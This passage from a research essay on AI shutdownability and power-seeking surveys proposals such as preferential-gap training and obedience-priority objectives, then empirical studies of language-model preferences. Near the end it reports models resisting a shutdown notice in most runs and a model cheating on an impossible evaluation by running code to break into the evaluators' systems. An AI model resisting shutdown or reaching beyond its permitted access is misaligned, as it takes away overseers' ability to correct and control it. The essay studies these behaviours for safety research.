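| Network trained with A2C, new grids | 0.00 and 0.77 | 0.64 and 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, new tasks | 0.71 and 1.00 | 0.94 and 1.00 |

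The networks with the new reward did worse than the others on their training grids but better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice keeps a network from memorizing the grids it trains on. Nobody will know $m$ for a real task, which is a practical obstacle. In a separate test without the division by $m$, Thornley and colleagues found that Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough.

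These scores show that the training makes the models choose randomly between lengths. A set of 500 questions, including the speech-writing one, tests whether the models also refuse to give anything up for more time. Training had included no gambles of this kind. Qwen's average probability of interfering with its shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Interference was each model's more likely answer on more than half of the questions before training and on fewer than 1 per cent afterwards.

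This is encouraging, but the no-payment condition requires the probability of interfering to be zero. If Qwen chose its actions by sampling from its own probabilities, it would still interfere about three times in ten. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model had the option to influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. All these models chose from a list of described actions, and none had a real off-switch to disable.

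The control questions also suggest that the two larger models learned different things. An agent with the intended preferences should interfere when doing so would improve the score at every length. Qwen tended to interfere in these cases, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned something closer to "don't touch the shutdown odds", which is safe in these tests but isn't the pattern the proof is about.

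Another gap is that POST by itself guarantees nothing about successors the agent creates, as a defender of the proposal conceded in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agent would create them if doing so looked like a good enough move for each length of life. The defender added that exact copies would share the agent's preferences, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep its creations secret, so people would probably notice them.

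### What random choice costs

Thorstad thinks these agents give up too much. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This leaves out that paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, an agent that does its best for each length of life ignores its effect on how long it lives.

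Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 10. An agent that plays perfectly and chooses each game equally often averages 5.5 coins. Its Usefulness is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{1} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{10}{10} = 1$, the highest possible score. An agent that always chooses the long game gets 10 coins and the same score. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the first agent would average about 500 fewer coins per game than the second, and its Usefulness would still be 1.

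Before Thorstad wrote, Cullen and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, which the expected number of coins would capture better. They rejected that measure because an agent could score highly only by always choosing the longer game, the preference they want to remove. They answer the worry that their agents would be less useful with Thornley's argument that such an agent, when working in the world, would act roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. A person like that can still work hard and plan well.

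In the coin example, the loss disappears if someone other than the agent sets the game's length. The agent collects 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one, as any good player would, and an operator who wants 10 coins can choose the long game. The team has not yet tested whether agents trained this way are useful in the ordinary sense.

Some of the loss in performance comes from the goal rather than the method. In the speech-writing example, the agent that doesn't change the odds gives up half a point of expected score, but so would any other agent that refuses to give up anything for more time. This matters most when a machine has to maintain itself. A probe on another planet might not clean its solar panels if the only benefit were a longer working life. Thorstad would prefer an agent that keeps itself running until people ask it to stop, which would avoid this loss. But engineers would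 then need confidence that it will stop when asked and won't prevent people from asking. He thinks the case for the danger may be too weak to justify giving up performance to guard against it.

### Putting obedience first

Two other proposals from 2025 change a different part of the model. They let the agent have preferences about how long it runs, but require it to rank obedience above everything else.

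Nayebi proves a no-go theorem about single reward functions and designs an agent to avoid it. The environments in his proof contain an "off" action after which reward is always zero, a way to tamper with the reward that yields more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. His agent instead has five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

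Weights enforce the ranking. Suppose the task's value can range from −10 to 10, and the five weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Refusing to wait lowers the agent's total score by 86, because its score for waiting, which has a weight of 43, falls from +1 to −1. The most it could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits. The method requires a limit on the task's value.

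Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning these objectives lead to only a small chance of failure. But the proof requires the errors to stay within a bound for every possible history, including ones unlike anything in training, and engineers currently have no way to check that.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, remove the need for a limit by making obedience infinitely more important than the task. Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough of a small benefit outweighs any large one. They instead use a ranking that works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares options by how well they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Whether following the instruction means staying on or shutting down depends on what the person has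 said, so the agent has no standing preference for either.

The human may also have incomplete preferences. A person who has to choose between two things they can't compare may answer differently on different days. This looks irrational to the robot, and in the off-switch game a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational human. The robot should therefore allow for answers such as "I can't say".

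When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that gives obedience infinite priority will give up any amount of useful work for the smallest reduction in its chance of ever disobeying. Finite weights avoid this, but then a large enough benefit could outweigh obedience, which is why Nayebi needs the limit.

### Preferences definite enough to shape

All of these designs assume that training can give a system a particular pattern of preferences that will hold in new situations. This is less demanding than it sounds, because under Thornley's definition of preference, the system's choices only have to follow the pattern. The system doesn't need a utility function, and nobody has to find anything inside it that corresponds to a desire.

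But the proof requires the system to do more than choose randomly between short and long games. The system must also avoid options it likes less than others, and its lack of preference between two options must make it unwilling to give anything up to change their odds. Thornley and colleagues call this part of the argument plausible but somewhat speculative. The proof doesn't apply to a language model that has only learned to divide its answers equally on questions in a certain format.

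Existing systems already violate the theorems' conditions, but that also isn't enough. The proposal needs gaps in a system's preferences between lives of different lengths, and firm preferences everywhere else that matters. If a model's choices change with the wording of a question, so that no complete ranking fits them, the model violates Completeness. But its gaps are in arbitrary places and may not include the one between shutting down and carrying on.

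Thornley and colleagues offer this as a second line of defence in case a system learns bad goals, but they acknowledge that if training can't reliably instil good goals, it may not reliably instil POST either. They expect POST to be easier because engineers can observe how long a system chose to run and reward it accurately, and because the rule is much simpler than human values. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

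## Whether the problems can be stated without the idealized agent

Thornley can use a false assumption to solve the shutdown problem only if the problem can still be stated for agents that violate the assumption. Thorstad's request for better evidence makes sense only if there is a well-defined claim that evidence could support or undermine. Turner accepts some questions about power as real and rejects others as products of a bad model. So for each way of stating the problems, we need to know whether the idealized agent is part of the question or only part of an argument for one of the answers.

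### A test for false presuppositions

In 1950 the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that the sentence "The king of France is wise" was neither true nor false, because France had no king. The sentence *presupposes* that France has one. Belnap (1969), in *Questions*, applied the same idea to questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* gives the definition that Belnap later published with Thomas Steel: a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a correct answer.

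For example, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it didn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. The reply "There was no meeting" is a *corrective answer*, which is true and useful but rejects the question.

The wording of a question doesn't always settle what it presupposes. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" may be a yes-or-no question, and if Jones lives in France the correct answer is "no". It may also be a request to pick one of the three countries, and then it has no correct answer. Questions about machines can be ambiguous in the same way. If someone asks whether a robot wants coffee, reward or survival, and the robot has no wants, the correct answer is "no" on the first reading, and there is no correct answer on the second.

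The shutdown problem is an instruction to design something, not a question. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* suggests treating a question or instruction as inheriting the presuppositions of the statements naturally associated with it. For a question, these are its possible answers, and for an instruction, the obvious candidate is the statement that somebody has carried it out.

This gives a test that we can apply to any version of the two problems:

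1. Write the problem down as a question or an instruction.
2. List what must exist, or be true, for any answer to be correct.
3. Cross out whatever is true only of the idealized agent.
4. Ask what observation would answer the question that remains.

The last step isn't part of Belnap's theory, and failing it doesn't make a question ill-posed. The question of what Elizabeth I thought on her fortieth birthday has an answer, even though nobody can now observe her thoughts. The step is there because people who want to build safe machines need questions they can investigate.

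### Seven ways to put the question

The question "What would the optimal policy for the robot's training reward do?" has an answer, which we found for the coffee robot by comparing 0.891 with 0.980. But the question can't be stated without the optimal policy, because it is about that policy and not the trained robot. The danger is that someone will mistake the answer for a fact about the trained robot.

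Asking "Which utility function is it maximizing?" presupposes that there is exactly one. That assumption can fail because no function fits, as with Omohundro's driver, whose preferences among three cities were circular.

It can also fail because too many functions fit. A function that gives every outcome the same number fits every robot, since all actions are then equally good. We can also fit any robot with a function that gives 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what it would do anyway, and 0 to the rest. Even a robot that spins in circles all day maximizes such a function. To get a useful answer, we have to limit what the function can be about, for example to the number of cups delivered. The claim that some such function fits the robot's choices can then be false.

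It was reasonable to ask which utility function would make the agent in the 2015 model indifferent to its button, because that agent maximizes whatever function its programmers write. Asking the same question about a trained system presupposes that the system has a utility function and that engineers can set it. We can avoid both assumptions by asking what training would lead the system to leave its button alone.

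The question "Will it interfere when told to stop?" can be asked without mentioning utility or optimality. It presupposes that somebody tells the system to stop while it can interfere. If nobody ever does, the question resembles the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" Replying that Ann isn't coming removes the issue without resolving it in the way the speaker wanted. Engineers can avoid this outcome by running a test in which someone tells the system to stop while it can interfere.

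| Formulation | What it takes for there to be an answer | What remains without the idealized agent |
|---|---|---|
| What would the optimal policy for its training reward do? | A reward function and an exact model of the environment | Nothing, since the answer is about the policy and not the system |
| Which utility function is it maximizing? | Exactly one function, apart from changes of scale, that fits its choices | Perhaps nothing, because no function fits or too many do |
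| Which utility function would make it indifferent to its button? | A utility function that engineers can set | A different question, about which training would have this effect |
| Will it interfere when told to stop? | Somebody who tells it to stop while it can interfere | The whole question; engineers can stage the situation and count |
| Will it gain more access than its task needs? | A standard for when the task is done well enough | The whole question; engineers can compare its access with the least that meets the standard |
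| Does it do its other work competently? | A standard for the work | The whole question; people can score the work |
| Does it act as if it wants to stay on? | Only the system and its behaviour, since "no" is a correct answer if there is no such pattern | The whole question; engineers can change the threat and see whether the behaviour changes with it |

The last four rows concern what a system does, and their answers don't depend on any theorem about optimal policies, so we can reject the claim that the power and shutdown problems are ill-posed as a whole. But the theorems were also supposed to give us a reason to expect worrying answers, and rewording the questions doesn't provide one.

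### Competence, power and trying

A sceptic could object that the rewording only hides the agent's goals, because utility functions remain in half of the problem. Thornley's shutdown problem requires an agent that "otherwise" pursues goals competently, and Thorstad keeps this clause in his restatement. Power, as measured in the theorems, is the ability to achieve many goals.

The objection is correct for the 2015 version, because its fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise maximize $U_N$, and a system that maximizes nothing can't do that. Thornley's clause is easier to save, because the goals can belong to the people who assign the work. The coin-collecting experiments score an agent by the share of the available coins it picks up, which can be calculated without a theory of what the agent wants. Thorstad would rather count the expected number of coins. This disagreement is about what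 people should want from the machine, and it would arise even if the machine had no goals of its own.

No list of tasks covers everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do, so "competently" remains vague. But a vague requirement can still have clear cases of success and failure, and a machine that does nothing clearly fails this one.

A stronger version of the objection is that perhaps no system can do long and difficult work well without stable preferences about outcomes, so anyone who wants a competent system will also get something close to the idealized agent. This may be true, but it is a hypothesis about how systems become competent, and people can look for evidence for or against it. If it is right, the idealized agent is a conclusion about trained systems, and the original question was still well-posed.

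Power is harder to define without the idealized agent. The formal measure averages what an agent in a given position could achieve over many possible goals, so it doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal. But it assumes the agent makes the best possible use of the position, which implies that people have the power to win the lottery. We can instead measure access by counting keys, accounts, money and computing time.

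Suppose the coffee robot's nearest kitchen is locked one day in fifty, and the office wants coffee on at least 95 per cent of days. A key to the building is enough, because with it the robot succeeds on 98 per cent of days. If the office wants coffee on 99 per cent of days, the robot also needs access to a second kitchen. A master key that opens every room, including the one with the robot's off-switch, is more than it needs to meet either standard.

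Some tasks have no such standard. If the owner tells a system to make as much money as possible, the task doesn't determine how much access the system needs, and the question has no answer until someone sets a limit. Measuring access also misses part of what people fear, because a system could gain influence by persuading its users without obtaining any new permissions.

The word "try" is also a problem, because Thornley's agent must not *try* to prevent the pressing of its button. A robot that always parks its trolley by the sink may block a switch on the wall behind it. We could move the switch to see whether the robot is trying to block it. If the robot still parks by the sink, it was blocking the switch by accident, but if it parks in front of the switch wherever we put it, it is natural to say that the robot is trying to block it. Engineers would want to fix both robots, but they should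 expect the second to find other ways of blocking the switch.

Thornley treats wanting similarly, noting in a footnote that readers who dislike talk of machines knowing and wanting things can instead imagine an agent that only acts like it does. MuZero, for example, acts like it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and like it wants to checkmate its opponent.

This removes the assumption that there is a desire inside the machine. But if every as-if description counted, the test would be too easy to pass, since the spinning robot acts as if it wants to spin. The description of MuZero is useful because it predicts moves in positions nobody has seen before. An as-if want therefore has to be a pattern that extends to new cases, and a system may not have one.

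The shutdown problem can be stated using only the as-if reading, because a system without such patterns can still block its shutdown button or leave it alone. Thornley's theorems require more than this reading, because a system could act as if it wants to stay on in most situations and still violate their conditions.

### What the assumption of optimality is for

When a false assumption is part of the argument but not part of the question, how much its falsity matters depends on what the assumption was for. The economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981) replied in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility* assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter. A *domain* assumption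 states where the theory applies. A *heuristic* assumption simplifies the early steps of the reasoning and is supposed to be removed later.

The assumption "there is no air" can be any of these. It is a negligibility assumption when applied to a hammer dropped from a table, a domain assumption if the theory is meant only for places like the Moon, and a heuristic assumption if a textbook starts with it and adds air resistance later.

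People have defended optimality in all three ways:

- As a negligibility assumption, it states that very capable systems will be so close to optimal that the difference doesn't matter. The coffee robot that leaves its switch alone and still earns 99 per cent of the best possible reward is a counterexample.
- As a domain assumption, it limits the theorems to optimal policies. This makes them safe from the objection and silent about trained systems.
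- As a heuristic assumption, it is a first step. Its value then depends on whether anyone takes the next one, as Turner and Tadepalli tried to.

Musgrave conjectured that criticism can turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. Something similar happened here, though less neatly. Turner and colleagues used optimal agents as a stand-in for highly intelligent ones, and when Ngo objected, Turner defended optimality as a relaxed problem. But the early version of the paper had already limited its scope, so the different defences coexisted. A reader could accept the theorems because of their limited scope and then draw conclusions that hold only if optimal agents are a good stand-in for highly intelligent ones.

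A convenient assumption can also create an apparent fact that people then try to explain. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, describes a case from economics. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed a way to measure productivity growth. It required the cost of producing one more unit, for which there were no data, so Solow assumed perfect competition, which makes that cost equal to the price. Measured this way, productivity growth rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later argued that the assumption caused at least part of this pattern, because firms often charge more than perfect competition would allow. If so, people who asked why productivity followed the business cycle were partly trying to explain something that hadn't happened, though it still made sense to ask how fast productivity was growing.

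The 10/11 figure from the textbook grid could mislead people in the same way, because asking why AI systems would resist shutdown ten times out of eleven assumes that they would.

### When the limit is a different kind of thing

A distinction by the philosopher of science John Norton explains why Ngo thought that optimal policies were worse than merely inaccurate, which Musgrave's categories don't explain. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) defines an *approximation* as an inexact description of the system we care about, and an *idealization* as another system, real or imaginary, whose properties we use as an inexact description of the first.

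For example, a stone falling from rest through thin air at first has a speed of roughly $gt$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. We can turn this approximation into an idealization by imagining a second stone that falls in a vacuum, where the formula is exact.

Promotion can go wrong if the imaginary system is the end point of an infinite process. Norton stretches a ball of radius 1 in two different ways:

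- If we cut the ball in half and insert a longer and longer cylinder, the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. The end point is an infinite cylinder, which also has a ratio of 2, so the cylinder is a good idealization of the long capsules.
- If we pull the ball into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. The end point is the same infinite cylinder, with its ratio of 2. The cylinder is therefore a poor guide to the ratio of even the longest ellipsoids.

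There may also be no end point. As a ball grows, its ratio of surface to volume approaches 0, but no infinitely large ball exists to have that ratio, because every point on a ball's surface is a finite distance from its centre.

Ngo makes a complaint of this kind when he says that an optimal policy is a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases or in an infinite limit. A robot with thirty yes-or-no sensors can distinguish about a billion situations. If its memory has room for a million entries, each entry has to cover about a thousand situations, and the robot will do whatever it learns to do in one of them in the others too. With more memory, each entry covers fewer situations, until at about a billion entries the robot can treat every situation separately.

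In a world that small, the end point does no harm, because engineers could build it. The real world has far more situations than any memory has entries, so every robot we could build must carry habits over from one situation to another, which the unlimited robot never has to do. As robots improve, their scores may approach the unlimited robot's score, just as the ellipsoids come to look like the cylinder. But what a robot does the first time a person reaches for its switch depends on the habits it carries over, and we can't infer those habits from the unlimited robot.

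Unlike Norton's figures, which follow from geometry, this argument depends on how the robot works. The argument is weaker for programs such as AlphaZero that search directly for high scores.

Norton notes that we can always demote an idealization by discarding the imaginary system and keeping the inexact description. Turner did something similar in his prediction about Kasparov, where he kept the claim that strong players avoid obvious mistakes but dropped the perfect player. Applying the demoted claim to trained systems still requires evidence about their goals.

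### Impossible computers

Researchers at MIRI gave nearly the opposite advice to Ngo's. They thought we should study impossible machines *because* such machines are simpler, and that if we can't solve a problem even for them, we don't understand it.

The essay *MIRI's Approach* explains that MIRI picks problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, whose only task is to make as much diamond as possible. The method doesn't matter, and diamond can be defined exactly in terms of carbon atoms and their bonds. Even so, nobody knew how to write the program when the essay appeared.

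If the task were to get a high score from an indestructible box, the computer would be fast enough to run every program that might be producing the scores, keep those that fit what it had seen, and choose the actions they predicted would score best. This doesn't work for diamond at any speed, because the programs predict scores without containing anything labelled as a carbon atom that the computer could count. MIRI concluded that a concept was missing.

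*Unbounded analysis* supports the method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible line of play to its end. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, but Shannon understood what work a chess machine had to do, which Poe had not.

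MIRI's aim was deconfusion, so it could also start from a question with a false presupposition. Deep Blue seems harmless partly because it reasons about a chessboard and not about the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world is, since even a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits seems to be doing it. MIRI thinks its own questions about this are probably confused, but uses them to indicate roughly where the missing concept is. Similarly, Michael Faraday worked from intuitions about electricity and magnetism that he could record only in notes and diagrams, before James Clerk Maxwell put them into equations.

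This is a good reply to anyone who would use the presupposition test to decide which topics to drop, but a weaker defence of the 2015 shutdown model. Failing at a simplified problem teaches us something about the real one only if the simplified one is easier. Extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because a programmer can leave it unused. Letting the programmers write any utility function they like also helps them. But requiring the agent to maximize a single utility function rules out some designs, including Thornley's agents with preferential gaps. The failure to find a suitable function may therefore mean that we don't understand shutdown, or only that a single utility function is the wrong tool.

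*Unbounded analysis* also warns that a researcher can simplify away the thing that was confusing, or hide it behind a symbol. For example, someone could write a formal paper about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and discover only when trying to program it that the phrase didn't specify any calculation. The function $U_S$ in the 2015 model, which is supposed to favour shutting down safely, comes close to being such a symbol.

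In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, Jacob Cannell suggested that if a problem looks impossible even with unlimited computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong. Another commenter applied this to the diamond machine. Part of that puzzle is how the machine can keep its goal when it discovers that carbon atoms are made of smaller things and replaces its model of the world. The commenter argued that this assumes a machine with one true model, whereas a machine with limited resources would switch between several models as needed. Asking how to translate "diamond" into the one true model would then presuppose something false, but it would still make sense to ask how the machine can keep track of diamonds across its different models.

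Nate Soares of MIRI answered Cannell with an example from the 1970s, when programmers wrote large collections of special rules to deal with an uncertain world. They could have concluded that nothing tidier was possible, but Judea Pearl and others then found general methods based on probability. Cannell replied that those methods took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced the rules almost everywhere. Soares had wondered whether a programmer from the future, asked how a machine builds its model of the world, might only be able to say that it uses a big neural net trained for a long time.

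That is largely how things turned out. MIRI had allowed for this in 2018, noting that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence. Engineers may likewise train a machine that leaves its shutdown button alone, and confirm this by watching it, before anyone can define what it means for a machine to want to stay on. But their observations would cover only the situations they had tested, and MIRI wanted a theory because it expected the dangerous situations to be ones that nobody could safely test.

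## Evidence from trained systems

Since 2025, researchers have tested much of what they can test safely, mostly on large language models. Some experiments measure whether these systems are becoming more like the idealized agents in the theorems. If they are, the theorems regain some relevance, even if the original reasons for assuming optimality or expected utility were poor. In other experiments, researchers give a system the chance to resist shutdown and record what it does. The results are direct evidence about whether the fear is justified, even without a theorem.

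### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. In one outcome the model receives a pet parrot, and in another AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. By asking repeatedly and in both orders, the team estimated how often each model would choose $x$ over $y$. They then looked for utilities that would explain these choices, letting the utility of each outcome $x$ vary randomly around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

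$$\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)\,/\,\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\,\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for $x$ is one unit higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger language models better. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver, became rarer as models grew, and for the largest models the chance that three random comparisons formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that ranked highest in their own fitted utilities more than 60 per cent of the time.

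These are the properties that the theorems assume, so the trend is good evidence for the view that trained systems will grow into expected-utility agents. But Mazeika and colleagues also offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and the exponential curve $\gamma^t$, which the power-seeking theorems use, fit the models' choices less well as the models got larger. A *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out, fit increasingly well.

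The difference affects how an agent plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by $1+0.2t$, where $t$ is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, which is worth about $917 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $294 and $306, so it prefers to wait, but after a year it will change its mind. An agent that multiplies value by $\gamma^t$ instead never changes its preference just because the payments are closer.

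The method may also mistake a preferential gap for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but an agent with a gap still has to answer A or B, and may split its answers evenly, as an indifferent agent would. Telling the two apart requires improving one option slightly and asking again.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a test of this general kind. Each of its "ladders" is a series of seven versions of an outcome. Models compare the versions with each other and with a separate statement. A model that prefers the higher versions to the lower ones should also choose them more often over the separate statement. Across 16 model configurations, preferences mostly pointed in a consistent direction but did not keep the steps in the order a coherent ranking requires. If a model chooses two neighboring versions equally often over the separate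 statement, that could be a preferential gap, but choosing the higher version less often than the lower one contradicts the model's own ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues also assume that any remaining inconsistency is random noise around one ranking. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, a standard version of this assumption implies that it will choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) measures how far models fall short of this pattern and finds a larger shortfall than noise would explain for every combination of model and dataset ($p < 0.01$). Circular preferences can still be uncommon, because inconsistencies can be rare without being random. The result suggests that a model may switch between several rankings, which is harder to reconcile with a single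 utility function than occasional random errors are.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what other people want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a mug and $50 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to exchange the mug for the lamp. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize such estimates. This is little evidence about the models' own preferences, but it is a problem for designs like the robot in the off-switch game, which acts on its estimate of a person's utility.

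### Choosing an outcome and working for it

An expected-utility agent uses the same utility function for every choice, including how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven newer models and again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average.

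The models then wrote pairs of competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations. Each prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry in each pair and from the bottom third for the other. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which was which, and preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

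When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of doing better. Their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, and the judges preferred it only 40.5 per cent of the time. The sponsor of the harmful causes was fictional too, and it still affected the work, which weakens the objection that the models didn't believe in the sponsor.

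So the rankings predict further answers to the questionnaire, but they didn't motivate the models' writing. This matters for Thornley's theorems, which assume that an agent reliably avoids options it likes less than others. A model could rank "I keep running" above "I am shut down" in every questionnaire and still do nothing to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, the results of Mazeika and colleagues on power and correction are only suggestive. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and also to outcomes in which their values would later change. Only the first finding is reassuring, but Mazeika and colleagues say that the second doesn't show present models resisting such changes.

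### Whether competence requires expected utility

People who expect the remaining inconsistencies to disappear usually rely on Omohundro's argument that an agent can be exploited if it doesn't maximize expected utility, and that a competent agent would avoid being exploited.

Thornley argued against this in a 2023 essay, "There are no coherence theorems". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to agents that meet certain conditions, including Completeness, and doesn't show that agents that violate them will lose anything. Thornley argued that none of the other theorems people cite shows this either, and that an agent can avoid bad trades even if its preferences stay incomplete. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that we can't infer that an agent will maximize expected utility from the fact that it avoids exploitation, and Thorstad cites him on the difficulties of treating artificial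 agents as maximizers.

A defender can drop the theorem and still expect agents to tend toward consistency. Turner accepted something like this when he agreed that an agent torn between dogs and diamonds would want to resolve the conflict. But in a trained system, the strength of this tendency depends on how much the inconsistency hurts performance during training. A programming model that keeps switching between files because its preferences are circular will fail its tasks, so training should correct it. If the same model has circular preferences about parrots, paintings and tax policy, its training score doesn't suffer, so training doesn't select against them. We should therefore expect consistency to improve first in the kinds of choices that affect the training score.

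Arguments for danger still often depend on the stronger assumption. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, even if its goal is human welfare, because it could manage the few people who hold the override without harming everyone else. Clark assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover an agent with the kind of preference gaps Thornley proposes. He also calls it an open question whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a loss.

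### Consistent mistakes and inconsistent ones

A system could have inconsistent preferences on paper and still pursue the wrong goal steadily in practice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such steadiness in models' mistakes. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a system's average squared error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. For example, if a robot is supposed to park at a mark on the floor but always stops three metres to the left, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second robot that stops three metres to the left or three metres to the right, with equal probability, has the same average squared error. But its average position is right, so all of the error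 comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would look like the first robot.

"The Hot Mess of AI" reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent, although about as accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

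Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at learning the correct goal than at pursuing it consistently.

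This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues studied long chains of reasoning and action, in which small deviations add up. A system that ranks outcomes consistently may still be unable to carry out a long plan to achieve one of them.

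Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their tasks only partly support this, because the tasks had known right answers and the team believes training had rewarded roughly the right thing. The team warns that if training rewards the wrong thing, which is the case that most worries alignment researchers, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Variance in the details can also hide a steady goal. For example, a coffee robot might disable its off-switch every day but use a different method each time.

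Engineers can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They point out that a system acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. But it could compare several proposals before each action, so a system built from many copies of an inconsistent model isn't necessarily inconsistent itself.

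### Cheating for a score

Neither the policy-gradient formula nor the behaviour of recent models settles whether a trained system will want reward. Testers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, look for models that cheat in evaluations, and they once accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity test that nobody could solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but the model did no damage and leaked nothing.

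We would expect that from a system that aims for a high score, but also from one that aims to finish its task or has learned from many earlier tasks to get past obstacles. To distinguish these explanations, testers would have to separate the score from the task. They could, for instance, let a model find out that a faulty grader will record a success whatever the model does. A model pursuing only the score could then stop working, while one pursuing the task would carry on.

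The incident is more informative about power, since the model tried to enter systems that were not part of its task. Having a task it couldn't complete honestly was enough to lead it to do this, without any grand plan. We can't infer from one incident how common such attempts are, and AISI's counts of cheating are lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

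In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. They counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and kept answering. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

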